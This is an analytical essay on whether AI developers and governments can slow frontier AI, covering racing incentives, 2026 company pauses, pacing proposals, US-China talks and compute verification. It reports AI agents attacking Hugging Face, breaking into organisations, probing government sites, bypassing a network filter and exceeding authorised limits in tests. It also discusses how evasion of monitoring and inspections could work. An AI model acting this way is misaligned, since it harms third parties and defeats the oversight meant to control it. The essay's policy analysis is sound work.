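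Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also think that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain. Developers could reduce the winner's gains, for instance with a windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea using Armstrong and colleagues' model. A windfall clause seems more practical for companies than for governments, since it would be hard to hold a country to its promise once it had a decisive military advantage.

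### Whether both sides believe in the danger

Restraint also requires both players to take the risk seriously. If racing has a probability q of causing a disaster, racing against a rival that pauses pays whenever

C < (0.5 − q) / q.

A player that puts the risk at 15% stops wanting to race alone once C passes 2.3. At 5% the threshold is 9, and at 1% it is 49. So two governments could consider extinction equally bad and still make opposite choices, if one agrees with the most worried experts about the risk and the other agrees with the sceptics.

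One sceptical side is enough to start a race. Suppose both sides set C at 10, but one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 1%. The worried side would pause if its rival did. The sceptical side expects 0.89 from racing against a pause and only 0.5 from pausing, so it races. The worried side foresees this and races too, although it expects a loss. If the sceptical side changed its mind, that wouldn't help much unless the worried side knew.

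Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is surely true of a country that believes the AI would wipe out humanity. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is spreading among governments, and cite two documents from 2023, the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his view that "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that the White House cares much more about winning than about the risk.

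Beliefs about the rival matter just as much, and people can change them by talking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 critique, argues that Aschenbrenner's account of an unavoidable contest helps create the dangerous world it describes. That is quite possible in a trust dilemma. If C is 5 and American officials think China has a 60% chance of pausing, they should pause. If a persuasive essay lowers their estimate to 40%, they should race, even though nothing in China has changed.

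## What happened when AI companies tried to slow down

For about three years after people first asked for a pause, the leading AI companies almost never stopped work that they could have continued. In 2026 several of them stopped some of their work, usually for a few weeks and usually after something had gone wrong. These pauses suggest that competition does not make it impossible to slow down.

### Letters asking for a pause

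In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk.

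No major laboratory announced a pause. Google was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, by May, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. But Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked, but apparently because it had other plans, and a pause is evidence against the competition claim only if the company gives something up.

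The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asked for a prohibition instead of a six-month pause. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but the heads of the leading American developers did not. Their companies kept working towards more capable AI.

In the next letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the AI companies asked for tools to pace development. An employer could accept this request without halting anything.

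### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In the safety policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, even if other companies did not pause. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this promise in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

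Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* describes another pledge from June, under which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did the same. The writer called it a pledge that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

Conditions like these are reasonable for one company that fears a less careful competitor, but if every company adopts them, each will wait for the others and none will slow down. The February condition would also seldom allow a pause. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have much of a lead.

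### What the companies stopped in the summer and autumn

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training because its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. It covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, but only when used to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

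OpenAI gave up training time, and its president, Greg Brockman, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it described halting external tests of its models' hacking skills. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post.

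The broadest pause came in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also attributes the pause to a model that gained unauthorised internet access. AP linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

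OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The pause probably lasted weeks at most, though its end is harder to date than its start. By 30 November OpenAI was describing the pause as something it had done in September, and its own figures show agents working on its research in October.

Around the same time, OpenAI shelved a new model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

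Most of these stoppages look like responses to emergencies, and the companies may still have wanted to beat their rivals. They also had selfish reasons to act, since a model that hacks strangers exposes its developer to lawsuits and angry regulators. But OpenAI did stop training its best models while its competitors were free to continue, which suggests that a company in this race can stop, at least briefly.

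### Amodei's call for a slower pace

A more deliberate slowdown began, at least nominally, with Amodei's essay of 12 September. He called for pacing because AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. He warned that even with pacing, "progress will still seem fast".

Under his three-part plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

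Altman published a longer statement a few days later. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as writing that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Older safety policies focused on the release of finished models, but the incidents of 2026 happened during testing and training. Altman also said companies didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before beginning.

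Amodei thinks competition can make companies more careful. In his second essay, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" but admits that a company at the front also accelerates the whole field.

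The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic then encourages its rivals to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's safety work because they want to be hired.

OpenAI's promise to match the evaluators is a good example of the effect Amodei describes. But thezvi finds that the companies have not given evaluators as much access as employees have, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

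Progress also showed little sign of slowing by the end of October. METR's visit to Anthropic, which ended almost seven weeks after the September essay, found progress there running about twice as fast as before. This shows that a company can endorse a slowdown while its models improve faster, but not that Amodei broke his word, because much of what METR measured came from work that began before September.

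### Six weeks

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay, although no incident had forced the company into one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples.

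Anthropic wanted the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

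StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is a forum post that quotes the announcement. One reader of the post reasonably thought the pause was more than a delay because researchers were also moved to safety work. A training run that starts six weeks late can catch up, but those researchers are no longer making the next model more capable.

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, makes it possible to check this roughly. The best score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so six weeks of progress are worth

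15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.

In September the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models were about two points apart, or seven weeks of progress at that rate. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks while OpenAI continued, a gap of that size would nearly double if Anthropic had been behind, or nearly close if it had been ahead. If progress is now twice as fast, Anthropic would lose about 3.5 points relative to OpenAI in those six weeks.

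Anthropic's loss is probably smaller than either figure, because it kept doing other work. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic could also keep improving models that had already been pretrained. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the same month that the new pretraining run would otherwise have started.

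Tech Trenches's more basic objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can see when the training begins. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". To Tech Trenches, this makes November's announcement look like publicity. But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company can face legal action for lying to investors in one. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something in its schedule.

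Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and postponed its own staff's full use of one such model. A company that keeps a model from customers but lets its researchers use it loses sales while its own progress continues. Restricting the model inside the company is more likely to slow the development of the next one. Anthropic had already done something like the first with Claude Mythos, which it held back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

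| Company | What it stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | External hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Followed break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the environments | Model releases |
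| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got past a network filter | End date unclear | Less capable models, which the pause did not cover |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | No new date reported | GPT-6 Astra was already out |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models |

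### Fourteen days, or ninety

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He does not think today's AI can build its successor without people, but he thinks it could in the near future. He calls letting AI build its successor this way "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

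A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would double the speed of their work, then during the two-week wait they do work that would have taken one week with the new model, so they lose seven days. On the same assumption, a 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer almost laughable. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the comparison so that the driver slows only to 85 km/h. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the capabilities he fears. Waiting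 14 days for each would add at most 84 days.

Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Six such waits would total 12 to 18 months. He compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because a fixed wait has the most effect when progress is fastest. A 60-day wait makes little difference if each generation takes a year to build. But if AI could build a better successor every week, a 60-day rule would let newly trained models feed back into research only about six times a year, compared with about 26 times under a 14-day rule.

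The waiting period is one of five elements in the federal law that Amodei proposes. As UA.News describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for biological and cyber dangers, loss of control and threats to national security. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.
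- Companies would have to admit the outside evaluators, much as banks have supervisors working alongside their staff.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without suitable safeguards, and an agency would set the levels. The law could instead limit the computing power that companies spend on new capabilities, but Amodei prefers the first method.

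It matters a great deal who decides what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that under the 14-day rule, Anthropic decides for itself. The distinction is unclear even to honest researchers. For example, the training method that made ChatGPT possible came out of research on how to make AI do what people want, but it also made language models far more useful to customers.

Thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts they would have much effect. He thinks a reluctant company could easily write a risk assessment that satisfies the law but reveals little. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and another that it actually follows.

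Others want far more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Casar responded by renewing his call for a ban on superintelligence.

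Amodei argues against a pause partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Thezvi asks how Anthropic would find out, and Amodei's promise means little without an answer. A company could answer by naming in advance the test results that would make it stop.

A law would also take time. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

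### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with a limit that society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system.

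Their plan would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing. Monitoring is becoming harder. Researchers now read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but Brockman expects future models to do more of their computation without writing it down.

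To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and has promised to publish its own results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. If a model divides a text into N pieces and gives the whole text a probability P, its perplexity is

P^(−1/N).

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece as if it had four equally likely options.

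Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. One reason is that they divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 1 in 65,536. The first splits it into 8 pieces and has a perplexity of 4, while the second splits it into 16 and has a perplexity of 2. The second looks much better, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Laboratories could fix this by agreeing on a common unit, such as the letter.

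Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity might miss the improvements that worry people most.

UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposal is more specific on both points. OpenAI is clearer about the obstacle. It says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

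Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. In 2023, they and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. These positions are compatible, because a company can refuse to build something it cannot stop others from building. But its refusal would protect people only if the others refused too. OpenAI asks every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

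### What rivals and investors did meanwhile

Google did not slow its releases. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

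The companies that called for a slower pace kept releasing models. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that made this point about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay.

Money is part of the reason. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, in what UA.News calls the largest stock-market listing in history. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It must now answer to many public shareholders, who can sell if growth disappoints.

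Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, but this is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the six-week delay. Tech Trenches warns that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so anyone who disliked it had already had the chance to stay away.

### Whether the warnings protect the leaders

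Critics have long suspected that AI companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's second essay. He said that only the richest laboratories could afford the lawyers, and that those laboratories would write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who would control it.

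In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks also worries about delay. He compares an AI regulator to America's motor vehicle offices, which are notorious for their queues, and says it would handicap the United States against China. Fortune replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The economist Alex Tabarrok rejects the charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry.

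The details of Amodei's proposal matter more than his motives. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for one federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei opposes both in his essay. His waiting period would also be hardest on the company with the best new model, which would often be Anthropic, and give weaker rivals time to catch up.

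But thresholds with expensive safeguards would make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier, even if nobody intended that. Anthropic's lobbying has also been less clear than the essay. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's leading lobbyists promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. If a later draft still overrides state laws, Le Pogam's suspicion will look much more plausible.

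### Which kinds of "cannot" survive

At least two AI developers have been willing to slow down. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models and shelved a release, and Anthropic postponed an important training run although no incident or law forced it to. But both companies gave up little. A company that accepts a six-week delay to protect its models from theft may not accept a two-year delay because alignment research is going badly.

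A company that slows down alone for a few weeks does not fall behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of restarting its largest training run, and Anthropic held its record listing while a delay was already under way. A longer pause could easily put a company behind. With a full year of no progress, it would forgo a gain of about 15 points on Epoch's index, more than seven times the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September. No leading developer has tried a pause that long, and Google's autumn releases suggest that at least one competitor would carry on.

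The companies haven't shown that they can slow down together. Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed a slower pace in September, but the commitment OpenAI matched was to admit evaluators, which doesn't itself slow anything. Each pause since then has been one company's decision, on its own terms. Less than three months passed between the first essay and the second, so it is too early to conclude that an agreement is impossible.

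It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce such an agreement. The public has to take Anthropic's word for when its training would have started, and evaluators still lack the access that Amodei first described. METR's visit is the most encouraging evidence so far, because outsiders went into a company that had promised to slow down and reported that it was speeding up, as an inspector would need to do. But they had to let the company remove most of their best evidence before they published.

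## Whether governments could agree on a slowdown, and what earlier moratoria show

Even if every American AI company agreed to slow down, Chinese companies could carry on, and no American law would stop them. This is the hardest problem for anyone who wants a slowdown, and how hard it is depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and whether the Chinese government would accept limits of its own.

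### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI compared Chinese models directly with the American frontier in January 2026 and found that they had trailed it by seven months on average since 2023, with a gap that varied between 4 and 14 months. Amodei puts China six to twelve months behind. Epoch also estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, based on the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open model with the same score on its Capabilities Index. People often apply this four-month figure to China as a whole because most of the leading open models are Chinese.

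Epoch compares released models on public tests. A developer can match a rival's scores by preparing for those tests or by training on the rival's outputs, but its model may still do worse on unfamiliar work. American companies also use their best models internally before releasing them. A Chinese company four months behind Anthropic's latest release could therefore be much further behind Anthropic's best model. Amodei's figure is a judgement about the overall American lead. He knows about Anthropic's unreleased models but can't see inside Chinese laboratories.

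### How much time the lead would buy

In September Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Suppose American developers lead by eight months and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts 16 months. In that time the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, so they gain eight months for safety work. If they stop completely, they use up the lead in eight months and gain the same amount of time.

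In general, developers who slow to a fraction f of their normal speed for T months give up

(1 − f) × T months of lead,

and they gain exactly that much time. The lead therefore buys about four months on Epoch's figure for open models and up to 12 on Amodei's. Lifland and his colleagues, who want many years, would find even the longer figure hopeless. Even Amodei's proposed waiting period might not fit. If researchers lost only half of each 90-day wait, six waits would cost nine months, which is longer than most estimates of the lead.

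But this assumes that Chinese developers would advance at full speed whatever the Americans did. If they learn partly from American models and published research, an American slowdown would slow them too. Suppose half of their progress depends on the Americans. When the Americans halve their speed, the Chinese fall to three-quarters of theirs. They would then take 32 months to close the eight-month lead, by which time the slowdown would have delayed American progress by 16 months. Nobody has measured how large this dependence is, though American officials who complain that Chinese companies copy American models must think it is considerable.

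A larger lead might not make Washington more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. One way to enlarge the lead is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is supposed to slow.

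Qian also argues that many of China's supposed advantages would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same material. These are good reasons to think that China would not leap ahead during a slowdown of a few months, but they apply less to a slowdown of several years, in which China could build a lot of chips.

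### Washington's position

President Trump has mostly opposed any brake on AI. In mid-September he told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the United States must beat China and that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He sounded less certain in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him as saying of AI that "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

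On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were "going to do some joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

At home, the administration relies on a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to agree on minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January 2027. These commitments do not limit how quickly the companies develop AI.

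### Beijing's position

Beijing rejected the September calls for a slowdown within two days. Asked about them, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said countries should develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). According to RBC-Ukraine, the ministry has also called AI development a general trend that nobody can stop. Americans make the same claim, citing competition from China.

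Guo was responding to an unattractive offer, though. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" to the world and pressed Washington to keep restricting chip sales. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept China behind. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the state-backed Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook". A refusal of those terms is weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to limits that applied equally to both countries, which nobody appears to have offered.

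Chinese experts who advise the government don't want a general slowdown either. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", but he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a state-linked institute for AI strategy, asked for mandatory reporting of incidents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Mint reports that China's internet regulator has updated its safety framework to cover the possibility that AI outgrows human control. Chinese and American worries therefore overlap somewhat on which systems are dangerous, but hardly at all on the overall pace of development.

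### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration held its own first dialogue with China on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi visited Washington that week, the White House announced that the two governments would hold another round of talks by November and set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

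Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

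Bessent's account is almost the only evidence of the military agreement. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the meeting. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that AI should remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

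None of these agreements limits AI development, and neither government has promised to train fewer or smaller models or to delay anything. The incident channel could still be valuable, because a swarm of runaway American agents that broke into Chinese computers would look much like an American attack. Shared tests would also be useful for any later limit on capabilities. But the Free Press Journal describes the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

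The US and China have made slow progress even on more familiar risks. Their armed forces meet regularly to discuss unsafe encounters. Beijing announced a memorandum on preventing accidents in September, but the two sides were still working on it in November (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)).

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which Sky News Arabia dates to 14 and 15 December. As of early December, few people expected much from the meeting. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure a "pact" on AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, he will probably begin with private talks and avoid any serious move in December. By the Manchester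 summit, one of the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover will have passed.

### What inspectors could count

To verify an agreement to slow down, inspectors would need to check something they can see, such as the data centres where frontier models are trained. These hold an enormous number of specialised chips and use as much electricity as a town. The models themselves are hard to search for because they are files that anyone can copy.

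Suppose two governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that. The run would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips, which would draw around 45 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment. Satellites can spot a site like that, and so can the local electricity company.

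The chips also come from very few places. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Governments could register each chip by serial number, owner and location as it left the factory. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check a random sample. If an owner had secretly moved 2% of its chips, checking 150 serial numbers would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

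Chips could also help prove their location. If a chip responds to a signal from a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, because the signal and reply can't travel faster than light.

Developers would have to report large training runs as well. The European Union already requires them to notify it about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the order on AI safety that Trump revoked set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check such reports. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. An inspector could compare the fingerprints with the developer's records and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the records were true.

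The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a registered facility.

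### How a developer could cheat

A cheat who spread the 10²⁶ run over a year instead of 90 days would need only about 8,000 chips. They would draw around 11 megawatts, which is easy to hide inside an ordinary industrial site. Smugglers could supply that many chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand American AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Huang has since admitted to the Senate that people smuggled some Nvidia chips, according to a headline in Folha de Pernambuco.

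For this reason, most verification plans combine several methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND describe six largely independent layers, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and rewards for whistleblowers. A hidden project would have to defeat all six. The researchers also say most of these methods need more development, so a treaty signed now could not rely on them.

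Better algorithms are a harder problem. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves roughly every eight months. If that continues, it will halve six times in four years, and a run that once needed 32,000 chips will need 500. A limit that is safe today would then be useless. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would soon have to inspect universities and small businesses. Scher and his colleagues also propose restricting research into better algorithms. That would be very intrusive and much harder to check, because people can come up with better algorithms without a data centre.

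Training methods are changing too. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, made up about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55% by late 2026. In much of this work, the model attempts tasks over and over. Developers can spread the work across many sites, and from outside it looks like ordinary use by customers, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model part of the large one's ability with far less computing power.

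A ban on the largest training runs looks enforceable within a few years if governments start building the tools now, unlike a ban on all research that might lead to superintelligence. The narrower ban might still gain a few years, far more than the United States could gain by slowing down alone until its rivals caught up.

### Export controls

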